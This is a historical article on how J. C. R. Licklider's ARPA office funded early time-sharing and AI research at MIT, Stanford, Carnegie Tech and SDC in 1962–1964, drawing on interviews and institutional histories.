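# J. C. R. Licklider at ARPA: how his office funded early AI research, 1962–1964

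## Why did the Pentagon hire a psychologist to fund computing, and what did he want?

Joseph Carl Robnett Licklider (1915–1990) was an American psychologist who directed computing research at the US Department of Defense's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) from October 1962 to 1964. His office was first called Command and Control Research but soon became the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), which grew into the largest federal funder of computing research. Under Licklider, it supported much of the early American work on artificial intelligence (AI), as well as large systems that let many people use one computer at once.

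The Eisenhower administration founded ARPA in February 1958, four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. According to the history that ARPA commissioned from Richard J. Barber Associates in 1975, the agency had half a billion dollars for fiscal year 1959, much of it for space projects, but then lost most of those projects to NASA and the armed services. By 1961 it had a little over $200 million a year and about seventy professional staff. Its main business was research on defense against ballistic missiles, and computing was a small, late addition.

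### Batch processing, time-sharing and SAGE

Most computers of the time ran by batch processing. As Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* describes it, a user punched a program onto cards, left them at a computer center for an operator to run, and came back later that day or some days after for a printout. This kept an expensive machine busy, and it suited problems that a person could think through completely beforehand. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), Licklider used battle planning as an example of a problem it did not suit. A commander would formulate his question one day and spend the next with a programmer. The following week, the computer would take 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to run it, then print a 20-foot sheet of numbers that only suggested a tactic to try out in simulation. The battle would be over before the second step of planning had begun.

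Licklider wanted interactive computing, in which a person at a console gets the computer's response at once and can act on it. The obstacle was cost, because a person at a console spends most of the time reading and thinking, and a large computer serving only that person would be idle for most of the session. Time-sharing avoids this waste by switching the processor among many users so rapidly that each seems to have the machine alone.

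Licklider had come to computers through air defense. Command and control is the military term for how commanders gather information and issue orders to direct their forces, and the major computerized example of the 1950s was SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. MITRE, an engineering firm that gave the Air Force technical support on SAGE, described it as a computer-based system for detecting, identifying and tracking aircraft that threatened North America, and for controlling their interception. Digital computers at regional Direction Centers combined the incoming data into a picture of the air situation, which operators worked with at consoles. When SAGE went into operation in 1958, intercontinental missiles had already made a defense against bombers out of date.

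Licklider regularly took part in military summer studies. The encyclopedia entry *Licklider, Joseph Carl Robnett* lists studies of undersea warfare, air defense and battlefield surveillance. The air-defense study, Project Charles at MIT in the early 1950s, needed "one psychologist and 20 physicists," he told Aspray and Norberg (1988) in *J. C. R. Licklider Interview*. The study led to the SAGE air-defense system. MIT then set up Lincoln Laboratory to develop the system, and Licklider became co-director of its radar-display work, according to *Extending Interactivity* (2019). He and an engineer, Herbert Weiss, assembled a group of half experimental psychologists and half electrical engineers. Among other things, the group looked for ways to store several seconds of radar returns and plot them as tracks instead of isolated blips, using color to show which end of a track was more recent.

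At Lincoln, Licklider also got his first real push toward digital machines from Wesley Clark, who designed the laboratory's experimental TX-2 computer. Licklider had been modeling the brain on analog equipment and had reached its limits, and Clark urged him to spend a couple of hours a day on the TX-2. In 1957 Licklider left MIT for Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), an acoustics consulting firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on the understanding that the firm would buy a digital computer. The first one took two and a half days to solve a model that his analog computer solved 30 times a second. The next was the prototype of the PDP-1, a small, fast machine with a display screen. Licklider sat at its console for four or five hours a day, and he said those hours made him "a true believer." The BBN group worked with John McCarthy, an AI researcher then at MIT, and others to build a time-sharing system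 on it, for two users at first and later five. Licklider considered this little more than an exercise, because so weak a computer left almost nothing to share.

### What ARPA already had

The Pentagon's interest in computing arose separately, from the Kennedy administration's push for better command and control. In June 1961 the office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering assigned ARPA to develop it. ARPA asked the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that worked for the Pentagon, to study how computers might help.

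The institute's study group delivered its report, *Computers in Command and Control*, in November 1961. Its members took an automated system as the ultimate goal. They also thought that people commonly overrated what computers could yet do, and they expected a commander's staff to go on doing most of the information processing. They recommended research on four subjects:

- better techniques for formulating, analyzing and programming problems
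- procedures and languages for communication between machines and their users
- pattern perception, concept formation, problem solving, learning and decision making
- more dependable computers and associated hardware.

The third item describes AI without using the term, so the Pentagon had AI on its list almost a year before Licklider arrived. The study group never mentioned time-sharing, probably because the time-shared systems of around 1960 could not support the intensive use of displays that a command post would need. Licklider himself later added time-sharing to the program and gave it priority.

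ARPA also had a contractor, the System Development Corporation (SDC) of Santa Monica, which grew out of SAGE as its programming contractor. The Secretary of Defense's office had arranged, through ARPA, for SDC to do command-and-control research. Licklider told Aspray and Norberg he was "afraid" that somebody from SDC had spent a year in that office and managed to get the contract set up. It was IPTO's only contract when he took over, and it came with a large computer that SDC used for batch processing. The computer was one of a new set of four SAGE machines that the Air Force had decided not to go forward with.

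### How Ruina and Fubini recruited him

Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer from the University of Illinois, directed ARPA from 1961 to 1963. He wanted someone to build up the command-and-control work. He also wanted that person to look into behavioral science, because a defense advisory board had recommended that the Pentagon support more of it. His interest in behavioral science helps explain why he approached a psychologist. Licklider believed ARPA had hired him to run behavioral science and look after the SDC contract, and he did not think anyone had ever told him to run command and control.

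Licklider went to see Ruina with Fred Frick, a psychologist at Lincoln Laboratory. Both men found the job interesting, but neither wanted to leave his current work. Ruina then had Eugene Fubini, a senior official in the Pentagon's research office, give them a sales pitch, and Fubini persuaded them that one of them had to take it. They tossed a coin to decide which.

During these talks Licklider made the argument he would use for the next two years. The problems of command and control, he said, "were essentially problems of man computer interaction." He thought it ridiculous to base such systems on batch processing, because no commander could stop to write a program during a battle. Commanders needed a kind of computing that hardly existed, but people in Cambridge were eager to create it, and the same techniques would serve intelligence work and other parts of the military. Licklider recalled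 that Fubini and Ruina agreed completely.

Ruina remembered more doubt. In DARPA's interview *Dr. Jack Ruina* (2007), he called Licklider very imaginative but "sort of off in space a little bit," and said he had been "very hesitant in hiring him." The two accounts are compatible, since Licklider himself thought Ruina had gone along without being sure the idea was feasible. Ruina would have been reasonably happy with competent studies of command and control in the usual style, interactive computing might turn out to be something bigger, and the sums were small compared with those for missile defense. Licklider told Ruina afterwards that he had felt "a kind of benign neglect."

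That neglect let him redefine the job. Officials in the Secretary's office at first believed he ran a command-and-control office. Whenever he could, Licklider got them to say "interactive computing", and he thought they eventually believed that was what he was doing.

### An interim before the machines take over

Licklider criticized SAGE for making its operators assist the computer. In a November 1958 report to the Air Force, he said the designers had meant the system to be largely automatic and had then brought in people for the tasks that were impractical to automate. In 1960 he extended the criticism to large information and control systems in general, describing them as systems that "started out to be fully automatic but fell short of the goal."

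Licklider did not expect AI to make full automation workable soon. The 1958 report opens with a joke in which the President presses a golden button, the lights flash, and the computer says it is glad he asked that question. Licklider then estimated that machines alone could not do much militarily significant thinking for another 10 to 20 years.

Licklider instead proposed a partnership, which he called man-computer symbiosis. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work between decisions. His evidence was a record of his own working hours from the spring and summer of 1957, though he admitted that a sample of one was inadequate. He found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by looking for information, calculating or plotting graphs. Once he spent several hours putting six sets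 of measurements of speech intelligibility into comparable form, then saw the answer in a few seconds. A computer could do such tasks better, provided it could take them up in whatever order his thinking required.

Licklider was conciliatory toward AI researchers. He noted that Herbert Gelernter's plane geometry program already proved theorems at about the pace of Brooklyn high-school students and made similar errors. He wrote that it seemed worthwhile to avoid argument by "conceding dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone." He claimed only the time before that for symbiosis, "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers together would make the main intellectual advances. He took his dates from an Air Force study group, which estimated that machines would not be able to do much military thinking by themselves until 1980. That left about five years to develop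 symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500."

A range that wide is hardly a forecast, but his argument did not depend on one. Even 10 years of use would justify five years of development if those 10 years were, as he expected, "intellectually the most creative and exciting in the history of mankind." He had a firmer opinion about where the effort should go. Programs that worked out their own way to a goal had so far given only a "demonstration in principle." A simpler approach, in which a person at the console calls up ready-made routines by name and strings them together, looked likely to produce results sooner, and researchers had relatively neglected it.

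Licklider still supported AI research. In 1957 he had written a manuscript for another Air Force study, titled "The Truly SAGE System, or Toward a Man-Machine System for Thinking," which listed AI among the steps toward the system he wanted. He thought people and machines would work together more easily if engineers developed the machine partly in man's image. In 1961 he drafted a report called "The Cerebral Frontier" for a panel of the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board. By then AI and symbiosis were competing for the same money, and he presented symbiosis as the more practical of the two. But he recommended funding both, since able young researchers were eager to do the work. In November 1962, a month after he started at ARPA, he argued in a paper for a military congress that AI researchers were working on problems basic to command and control and that their tools were likely to be useful,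 but he did not promise an automated command post.

### The thinking center

Licklider put time-sharing first among the prerequisites for symbiosis, because a large computer was "too fast and too costly" for one person to think with. He expected a "thinking center" in 10 or 15 years, a shared computer that many people would use from their own consoles. It would do the work of a library, with better ways to store and find information. Wide-band lines would connect the centers, and users would split the cost of the memories and programs.

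Much of this was already in the 1957 manuscript. It describes centers that each have a large computer with a very extensive memory, which a number of people operate by time-sharing. Telecommunication channels connect the centers for related fields. The manuscript is one of the earliest known documents to use "time-sharing" for several people sharing a machine. Historians usually associate the idea with McCarthy, who wrote an MIT memo on it in 1959. Three decades later, Licklider credited the first writing on the subject to "a young Britisher" who had spoken at a meeting in Paris.

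At BBN, Licklider had a grant from the Council on Library Resources to explore how the idea applied to libraries. The group wanted to store the text and diagrams of whole books but had room for only about three short technical articles.

The thinking center helps explain why Licklider put time-sharing first, which otherwise looks like an odd choice for someone who cared above all about interaction. Clark had opposed time-sharing at MIT in 1960, and his TX-2 gave one user a screen and a light pen, which the early time-shared systems could not match. Saving money was also a weak argument in defense work, since the builders of military systems like SAGE had worried less about expense. By 1962 Licklider and Welden Clark were writing that costs had fallen far enough for one person to think in real time with a medium-sized computer. Small machines of that kind could have given quick responses,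 but Licklider needed a large shared computer to give many people access to one store of knowledge. His official case for time-sharing relied on the saving in cost, though his papers of 1957 and 1960 suggest that the shared store mattered to him at least as much.

McCarthy and his colleague Marvin Minsky wanted the same kind of machine for a different purpose. Licklider knew both men well: Minsky had attended his seminar at Harvard in the late 1940s, and both had been consultants at BBN. Licklider told Aspray and Norberg that McCarthy and Minsky were interested mainly in AI and tended to view man-computer interaction as "a neat and convenient thing" that made it possible to write AI programs. He expected a considerable interval before machines took over, and thought that working with the computer would be what mattered until then. This is Licklider's account of his friends' opinions, given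 a quarter of a century later, though it fits the distance he had kept from AI's "enthusiasts" in 1960. Despite the disagreement, IPTO could serve both purposes by paying for one time-shared machine, because a researcher correcting a theorem-proving program and an officer studying a display both needed a computer that responded at once.

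## How did he choose whom to fund, and how did the money move?

Licklider started at ARPA with a secretary, the SDC contract and one appointment, a review of his program by officials from the Bureau of the Budget. They were amused to learn that it was his first day, and he spent the meeting telling them what excited him about interactive computing. He recalled to Aspray and Norberg that the talk helped him greatly, because the officials became interested and later did not interfere with his funding.

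Licklider had come for one year and stayed until July 1964. With so little time, he did not want to spend any building a staff. His one senior assistant was Colonel Cleven, a flyer and astronomer who had twice escaped from German captivity. Licklider had looked for a war hero because the military would trust one. Cleven mainly listened to the many people who came with something to sell after hearing that the office had money. Licklider estimated that one in 30 or 40 had anything worth funding.

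### From a laboratory visit to a contract

Licklider found most of his researchers by traveling. Someone had warned him that a government employee could not write proposals for people and had to respond to suggestions. He got around this by asking researchers whether they would like one of the unwanted SAGE computers, and what they would do with it. Nobody wanted one, but the question started discussions that soon led to proposals from MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and several other places.

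Licklider cared more about the person than the institution. When he recruited young psychologists for Lincoln Laboratory in the 1950s, his rule was to hire anyone who scored 85 or better on the Miller Analogies Test, a test of verbal reasoning, whatever they had studied. At ARPA, he said, he could not give a professor an intelligence test, but he still tried to get the best people who might take an interest in his subject. He had heard many of them speak at computer meetings, and he found others through researchers he already trusted.

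This left out much of the country. Aspray pointed out that Wayne State, Michigan and Georgia Tech had sizable computing centers but did not seem to have received money. Licklider was surprised about Michigan, where he thought he had probably spent behavioral science funds. He answered that most computing centers ran on batch processing and held little promise for the research he wanted. That is a fair reason not to fund a computing center, but it does not explain how he would have found a promising researcher who worked at one and knew nobody in Cambridge. He had thought of creating a new center in Texas or the Midwest but never did.

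He was stricter about his former employer, BBN, which he refused to fund to avoid a conflict of interest. He had at first only taken leave from the firm, and he wrote the final report on its library study after moving to ARPA. When Leo Beranek, one of BBN's founders, went to ARPA to complain, Licklider told him to deal with the director's office instead. Licklider did fund people he knew from BBN. He gave a contract to a small company run by Edward Fredkin, a gifted programmer from his BBN group, so that Fredkin could take Cambridge's ideas to SDC. McCarthy and Minsky, who had both consulted for BBN, received money through their universities. These researchers were strong choices on merit, but excluding BBN did little to extend funding beyond people Licklider already knew.

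How much Licklider shaped a proposal depended on who was writing it. MIT's was his first, and he knew that many people would read it, so he asked for a "statesmanly" document and discussed it at length with Robert Fano, the MIT engineer who wrote it. In other cases, he said, he "practically wrote the proposal" himself. When some researchers could not see why a proposal needed milestones (stated points at which the work would have produced something), he told them not to ask. He turned down work he could not judge. He thought one visitor's mathematical technique was very good but could not tell whether it was original, so he sent the man to people who had money for mathematics.

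When Licklider liked a proposal, ARPA issued an ARPA order, and another defense office wrote the contract, paid for it with ARPA's money and assigned a monitor to make sure the progress reports came in. He usually went through the Office of Naval Research (ONR) and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, where he already had friends. With Marvin Denicoff of ONR, a handshake was enough to settle an arrangement. For urgent business he could use the Defense Supply Service in Washington, which was close to the Secretary's office. He believed he once went from concept to contract in two weeks.

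Few people could block Licklider's funding decisions. According to the National Research Council's history *The Organization of Federal Support* (1999), IPTO did not send proposals to outside reviewers, and ARPA could award contracts without competition. Robert Taylor, who ran IPTO later in the 1960s, recalled that a program manager had to convince only two people, the head of his office and the director of ARPA. Licklider was himself the head of the office, so he had to convince only Ruina, the director. An official in the Secretary's office who wanted the money spent on something quite different once tried to interfere by getting a younger man to write a letter doubting the value of Licklider's work. The younger man came to Licklider first, and they agreed to forget about it.

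Licklider admitted that officials could point to his ARPA budget as a reason why ONR needed no more money for computing, and he called the effect on other funders "inhibitory." He added that these agencies also administered some of ARPA's money, so in a sense they had more than they would have had without it. However, ARPA had the final say over what that money was for.

Denicoff was willing to support AI when most other funders, as Licklider remembered, were afraid that they could not defend it. Licklider could choose quickly partly because other agencies had already tried out some of the people he chose. The National Research Council describes ONR as a talent agent that gave small contracts to researchers whom ARPA then funded on a larger scale. ONR had paid for early time-sharing work at MIT, and the Air Force office had supported Douglas Engelbart's work on interactive computing at Stanford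 Research Institute.

### Fourteen million dollars and ten laboratories

Licklider described his first budget from memory in an interview 26 years later. He put the total at about $14 million. He said at one point that the SDC contract was $9 million and at another that it was "probably seven", which would leave between $5 million and $7 million for everyone else.

He wanted about ten laboratories. He thought $300,000 was the least that could do any good, since each place needed a computer and people to run it, and he wanted at least one laboratory to have well over $1 million. He also wanted to fund them for three years, because he would not be at ARPA long and hoped to get things "committed so it can't go away." If his figures for the laboratories were yearly ones, as they seem to have been, the cheapest version of the plan had nine laboratories at $300,000 and one at $1 million:

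| Millions of dollars | If SDC had $9 million | If SDC had $7 million |
|---|---|---|
| Left for other laboratories | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Cost of the ten for one year | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Cost of the ten for three years | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Shortfall on three-year funding | 6.1 | 4.1 |

Licklider could afford ten laboratories for a year, or the large one and two to four of the small ones for three years. In practice the large one, Project MAC, which came out of Fano's proposal, cost more than $1 million. The National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999) puts its annual budget at $2.3 million. With that figure, the ten would have cost $5 million a year, all he had left on the less favorable estimate, and $15 million over three years, more than his whole budget. Licklider himself said that three-year funding "essentially divides the amount of money I have got by three."

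To free up money, Licklider cut SDC's contract "a bit", since some of its work had not impressed him. He didn't cut more because he thought it was easier to get more money than to take it away from people who already had it.

There are too few documentary figures to check all of this. The National Research Council's history gives IPTO's budget as $15 million in 1965, the year after he left. The $14 million he remembered is therefore plausible for the mid-1960s, but he may have been thinking of a later budget than the one he found in October 1962. The same history lists multi-year funding among the ordinary tools that ARPA used well, so the obstacle to his plan was probably the amount of money rather than the rules.

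He wanted as many as ten because he had seen in Cambridge that groups doing related work made each other more credible. When only one group was doing something new, "nobody knew whether to believe it or not," but Harvard, MIT, Lincoln Laboratory and BBN were all doing related things. He hoped to reproduce this in California. He was also willing to fund two projects with the same goal. Herbert Teager at MIT and a group at the RAND Corporation, an Air Force think tank, were both developing tablets that let a user write to the computer by hand, with different electronics. Licklider did not mind which design won, but he thought he had better have two projects because people tended to "goof up on these."

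ARPA concentrated its money in a small number of places. The National Research Council credits this concentration with creating university groups large and secure enough to make real advances, and says the National Science Foundation, which had to consider geography, could not have done the same. The council also notes as a drawback that ARPA trained many young researchers at its chosen centers but did little to help them continue the same work at other universities.

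### The Intergalactic memo

Licklider expected his contractors to work as a group. When he funded MIT, he let people there know that he wanted "a lot of help," which he preferred to leave out of the written proposal. He meant that MIT people should be free to visit SDC, for example, or take time off from research to discuss where the field was going. He also brought his contractors together at computer society meetings, where they stayed up late talking and sometimes drinking.

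In the spring of 1963 Licklider called a meeting in Palo Alto, then had to postpone it because ARPA had given his office an urgent task. In his *Memorandum for Members and Affiliates of the Intergalactic Computer Network* (Licklider, 1963), dated April 23, he apologized for the delay and set out what he wanted to discuss. The memo went to 17 people at nine organizations, including the AI researchers McCarthy, Minsky, Allen Newell of Carnegie Tech and Edward Feigenbaum of Berkeley.

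Licklider used most of the memo to ask people who were about to write a great deal of software separately to coordinate their work. He asked them to show each other their plans before the plans were "entirely crystalized," so that they could see who depended on whom. He did not want rigid rules, but he saw no point in each center inventing its own symbol for a common instruction such as "type the contents of." He asked whether the main programming languages could take in list structures, which AI programmers relied on to handle symbols, so that AI would not need its own languages. He also worried about whether the large IBM machines could move programs in and out of memory fast enough for time-sharing to work well. The memo has come to look like a plan for the internet because it is best known for its title.

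Licklider introduces the network with a long example, in which he imagines himself at a console at SDC, fitting curves to data from a hearing experiment. He needs a program to plot the results, searches the other centers and finds one on a disc at Berkeley. It is in a different language from his own programs, but he brings it in and uses it. He then files his finished work under a name he chooses, and expects a warning from the system if the name breaks the network's conventions. For two centers to do this, they would have to agree at least on how to ask each other, "What language do you speak?"

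Licklider thought that most of the computers might work together "only on rare occasions," and he had no project to connect them. In Pelkey's *Interview of Joseph Carl Robnett (J.C.R.) Licklider* (2016), recorded in 1988, he said that "Intergalactic" was a deliberately grand, half-joking name for something nobody expected to reach soon. His contractors could do no more than get six or eight time-sharing systems running.

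### The military case for AI

The memo discusses defense in only one paragraph, near the end. Licklider had meant to review ARPA's interest in command and control but had to catch a plane. Instead, he wrote that the military "greatly needs solutions to many or most of the problems" that his readers would face in making good use of their new machines. He hoped they would see enough benefit in cooperating that they would solve those problems for their own reasons. ARPA would deal separately with any problem that arose only in military work.

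He used much the same argument for AI in "Artificial Intelligence, Military Intelligence, and Command and Control," a 1962 conference paper published in 1964. The National Research Council cites the paper for the view that AI was central to ARPA's mission because it was a key to advanced command-and-control systems. Licklider wrote more cautiously that AI's problems "happen to be relevant and basic" to command and control. He did not say that command and control would depend on AI, and he gave no date for when the military could expect results. This made the argument safe to use, since no early failure could disprove it, but it also gave officials no way to judge whether the research was succeeding.

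Licklider told Pelkey that in those years he had "fantastically good support" and did not have to justify himself constantly. When he did have to justify his spending, he compared his budget with what the Pentagon was spending on command and control by batch processing, and called his own share "small change."

Licklider told Aspray and Norberg that he tried to keep the discussion general, because the needs of soldiers and scientists were similar in general terms but differed in the details. In speech recognition, scientists wanted a machine that could follow continuous talk, while an intelligence agency might want one that could pick out a phrase such as "Secretary of Defense." Some projects could satisfy both groups, such as a program that did the work of a Morse code operator. It interested academics because it had to imitate the operator's planning, and the military would be content if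 it worked.

Licklider avoided requests for immediate results. One Pentagon official had an unconnected terminal in his office and wanted Licklider to link it to his 24 databases. Most of the databases ran on batch systems, and converting the records would have cost millions. Licklider told him he might have what he wanted in ten years.

### The same office in 1974

Licklider ran IPTO again from January 1974. This second term is only a rough test of how much his method had depended on the people above him, because computing had also changed a great deal in ten years. Telepolis quotes his complaint that Stephen Lukasik, then ARPA's director, believed "a proposal is not a proposal unless its got milestones." A Stanford proposal whose ideas Licklider thought excellent had to be completely restructured to include milestones.

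Licklider had already been writing milestones into other people's proposals in 1963, but he treated them as a formality then, and Ruina wanted only an occasional report on whether he was on track. Lukasik took milestones seriously, and he had also persuaded ARPA's managers to get their contractors onto the computer network that the agency had built since Licklider left. Licklider told Pelkey that this let the director micromanage everybody's project.

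George Heilmeier, a device physicist who succeeded Lukasik in January 1975, pressed Licklider to show what AI research was doing for the Defense Department. In April, Licklider warned his researchers in an email known as the "Easter Message" that ARPA's leadership was coming to "devalue basic research" in favor of work aimed directly at the Pentagon's pressing problems. According to Telepolis, ARPA then ended its speech understanding program, although it had met its milestones. Denicoff, who was still at ONR, believed that Heilmeier had wanted to eliminate AI altogether and had settled for ending the speech program.

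Licklider later partly blamed himself. Heilmeier had wanted to understand AI the way he understood liquid crystal displays, and Licklider doubted anyone could have explained it that way at the time. But he wished he had been more patient and had tried to give "a physicist's presentation," because Heilmeier went on to promote AI at Texas Instruments.

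## What did the money build at MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Tech and SDC?

By the spring of 1963 IPTO was funding nine organizations. Five were universities: MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Tech, Berkeley and UCLA. The others were SDC, Stanford Research Institute, the aerospace company Thompson Ramo Wooldridge, and Fredkin's small firm, Information International. Eight of the nine had some connection with time-sharing, and four (MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Tech and SDC) had money for AI.

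Most of this work was symbolic AI, in which a program represents a problem in symbols and solves it with explicit rules, search and heuristics (rules of thumb that usually help but can fail). People at all four places had begun work on AI, time-sharing or large programs before IPTO's money arrived.

### MIT: a project with existing parts

In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), McCarthy recalled how AI at MIT began. He and Minsky had just decided they wanted an AI project when Jerome Wiesner, head of MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics, came down the hall and asked what they needed. They asked for a room, a secretary, two programmers and a keypunch. Wiesner also gave them six graduate students in mathematics, whom he had promised to support from a large military contract and did not know what to do with.

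The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) dates the agreement to September 1957, while *A Marriage of Convenience*, by Chiou, Music and colleagues, dates the group's start to 1959. Either way, the armed services were paying for AI at MIT at least three years before Licklider went to ARPA. In this small group, McCarthy started work in 1958 on LISP, a programming language for handling lists of symbols, and a student wrote a program that found checkmates in three moves.

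MIT also had a working time-sharing system, the Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS). Fernando Corbató, assistant director of the MIT Computation Center, led the programmers who built it. They demonstrated it in November 1961 with four users on an IBM 709, according to Van Vleck's *Project MAC*. "Compatible" meant that the machine could keep running batch jobs at the same time.

MIT lacked a large computer to devote to time-sharing. IBM owned the Computation Center's machine and donated its use, with one shift for MIT, one for other New England colleges and one for IBM itself. In April 1961 an MIT study group proposed getting a large computer and modifying it, but none of the manufacturers it visited wanted to offer a time-sharing system. McCarthy thought his overly conservative cost estimate had made things worse by scaring the administration into stalling. He was then asked to study the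 demand for time-sharing, which he compared to asking ditch diggers whether they needed steam shovels, but he left for Stanford instead.

Licklider supplied the money for the plan. In November 1962 he and Robert Fano shared a train ride to Washington from a military conference in Hot Springs, Virginia. Fano was an authority on information theory who had taken a computing course from Corbató and McCarthy about two years earlier. Licklider suggested $2 million for 1963 and $3 million for the following year, if Fano could work out how to spend it. Fano drew on the study group's report to write the proposal between Thanksgiving and New Year's Day. MIT's dean of engineering had his secretary file it under "FF," for "Fano's Folly." ARPA authorized the funds on March 1, 1963, ONR awarded MIT $2,220,000 on its behalf, and Project MAC started on July 1.

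Licklider had hoped McCarthy would run the project. In the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with John McCarthy* (1989), McCarthy said he had heard that Licklider "virtually forced the project on MIT," though Fano described it as more of a joint decision. The timing suggests that Licklider took the initiative and set the scale, while much of the technical plan was already MIT's.

Licklider told Aspray and Norberg that, in return for funding, he wanted MIT's proposal to cover interactive computing and time-sharing, and to treat computers as being as much for communication as for calculation. He also wanted assurance that good people would do the work, and a summer study that would bring in researchers from across the industry. He did not tell MIT which groups to include, but he needed "an inventory of examples to make things concrete." He firmly expected these to include AI, Teager's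 writing tablet and a graphics display known as the Kludge. He would have been "very unhappy" without a project that modeled protein molecules, which he expected to be dramatic.

Fano proposed to build a computer system that many people could easily reach, use it in research and education, and train people in the field. He called MAC a project because its members would stay in their own departments and laboratories. The systems programmers took MAC to mean "Multiple Access Computing," and the AI researchers "Machine Aided Cognition."

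The summer study ran for six weeks in July and August 1963, with 57 visitors from universities, government and industry. MAC's own computer, an IBM 7094, had not arrived, so the visitors used teletypes to reach CTSS at the Computation Center and SDC's new time-sharing system in California. They wrote no final report because they had no important new conclusion to present. Fano called the study a "get acquainted party" and thought Licklider had intended it as one. The 7094 came in October, and CTSS was running on it in November. Project MAC had a staff of about 300 in its first year, including many people who already worked at MIT.

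The National Research Council puts AI's share at roughly a third of MAC's $2.3 million a year, or about $770,000. Minsky told the Academy of Achievement that he had received "a million dollars a year." The growth of MAC's budget probably accounts for most of the difference. Fano told Van Vleck in 2014 that the budget was $3 million a year, except in the first year, when it was smaller because ARPA had run out of money. A third of $3 million would match Minsky's figure. Minsky also said that it took him a while to reach that level of spending, so he was probably remembering the second year or later.

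Fano recalled that the AI laboratory had a separate contract, and he suspected that somebody did not trust him to give it enough money. But Aspray, when he interviewed McCarthy, understood that a single block grant had covered both groups for several years. The figures still agree if Fano was thinking of a later period. If the separate contract dates from 1963, however, some or all of Minsky's million came on top of MAC's budget, and AI received more than a third.

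Minsky's freedom in spending the money mattered as much as the amount. He said most managers had to choose between two ideas, but "I never had to make a choice. I'd do both." He hired young people who came to him with a promising idea, and for a time he had money to hire more of them than he could find.

Money for time-sharing supported the AI group, but the group did not always want time-sharing. McCarthy recalled that when it got its own computer, a PDP-6, members who were used to having a whole machine to themselves threatened to destroy it if anyone put time-sharing on it. They later wrote their own time-sharing system and named it the Incompatible Timesharing System, as a joke on the name of Corbató's. In 1970 the group split from Project MAC. Wiesner, by then MIT's provost, announced the new Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, with funding from ARPA, NASA and the National Science Foundation.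 The laboratory merged with MAC's successor, the Laboratory for Computer Science, in 2003, according to MIT CSAIL's *CSAIL 20/60 Timeline*.

### Stanford: a small contract, then a laboratory

McCarthy probably moved to Stanford in the fall of 1962, the date he gave in both interviews, although the National Research Council dates the move to 1963. He remembered that BBN's time-sharing system was finished in September 1962, just as he was leaving MIT. He had tried to put Stanford off by saying he would come only as a full professor, and to his surprise Stanford agreed.

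Before McCarthy had any ARPA money, Digital Equipment Corporation gave him a basic model of its PDP-1 computer. He then asked Licklider for a contract to do AI. McCarthy said Licklider was "sort of mad" at him and objected that the two of them had been too close at BBN. McCarthy suggested sending the proposal to outside reviewers. Licklider never did, but he eventually funded the work. McCarthy called the award a "small contract" in 1989 and a "fairly moderate grant" in 2007, but gave no figure.

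McCarthy supposed the contract paid for people, and nearly all of them were students. He thought the most interesting AI work on the PDP-1 was Raj Reddy's thesis on speech recognition, which used only a microphone and a converter that turned the sound into numbers, instead of the usual banks of filters. A program on the machine also proved that the first player can always win Kalah, a game of moving stones between pits, when each pit starts with three stones. The machine was not powerful enough to prove the same for four, five or six stones.

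The National Science Foundation, not IPTO, funded Stanford's first time-sharing system. McCarthy and Patrick Suppes, a colleague who wanted to use the PDP-1 for teaching, got the grant to enlarge the machine and build the system. McCarthy said that his ARPA work was "strictly AI" and that Stanford had no charter for research on time-sharing. Stanford therefore belongs only loosely among the eight organizations connected with time-sharing.

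The large laboratory came after Licklider had left ARPA. McCarthy wanted a PDP-6 with a big memory, partly to run LISP programs that reasoned in logic. It cost about as much as 30 years of one person's work. He also wanted to build robots. Most computer vision researchers were then trying to classify pictures, for example as letters of the alphabet, but a robot needs an object's position and shape to pick it up. In his first proposal for this work, McCarthy expected a robot to assemble a Heathkit, a hobbyist's electronics kit, within a couple of years, but in 1989 he said that nobody had yet done it.

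Ivan Sutherland, the computer graphics researcher who succeeded Licklider, approved the expansion. The National Research Council reports that IPTO's funding increase in 1965 paid for better computers and five major team projects. Like Licklider, Sutherland supervised lightly. When McCarthy asked to hire an executive officer, Sutherland agreed that McCarthy needed one, since he was the only contractor with a "perfect record" of never submitting a quarterly progress report. Licklider gave McCarthy a start at Stanford, but Sutherland approved the money that built the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

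### Carnegie Tech: $300,000 for a letter

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had the strongest results in AI before 1962. With Cliff Shaw, a programmer at RAND, they wrote the Logic Theorist, which by the summer of 1956 could prove theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Their General Problem Solver, first run in 1957, used heuristics to imitate how a person works through a problem. The Air Force paid for nearly all of the Logic Theorist through RAND, and the Air Force and ONR remained the Carnegie Tech group's main sources of money until the early 1960s.

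Newell recalled no shortage of funds in the 1950s, calling funding "just a zero issue" in the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with Allen Newell* (1991). RAND spent $800 a month on a line to a teletype in his Pittsburgh apartment so that he could work with Shaw in California. When the interviewer asked why Carnegie Tech had then gone to IPTO, Newell said that IPTO had come to them.

As Newell reconstructed it, Licklider had $300,000 of year-end money and six weeks to spend it. He wrote to Bert Green, the head of Carnegie Tech's psychology department, whom he knew from Lincoln Laboratory, and asked for a letter in return. The letter mentioned research in information processing, and Licklider required no proposal. The money went to a program in systems and communication sciences with about 15 graduate students. Newell and Alan Perlis, who ran the computation center, took charge of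 it.

Newell was unsure how many years the $300,000 covered, so the size of the award is hard to judge. Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Newell and Simon, estimated that a computer scientist could then expect at most $50,000 to $75,000 a year from the National Science Foundation. If the $300,000 was for one year, it was at least four times that. If it was for five years, it came to $60,000 a year, about the same as a large grant from the foundation. The interviewer thought it was the first installment of an award of more than $1 million, which would make the higher annual figure more likely.

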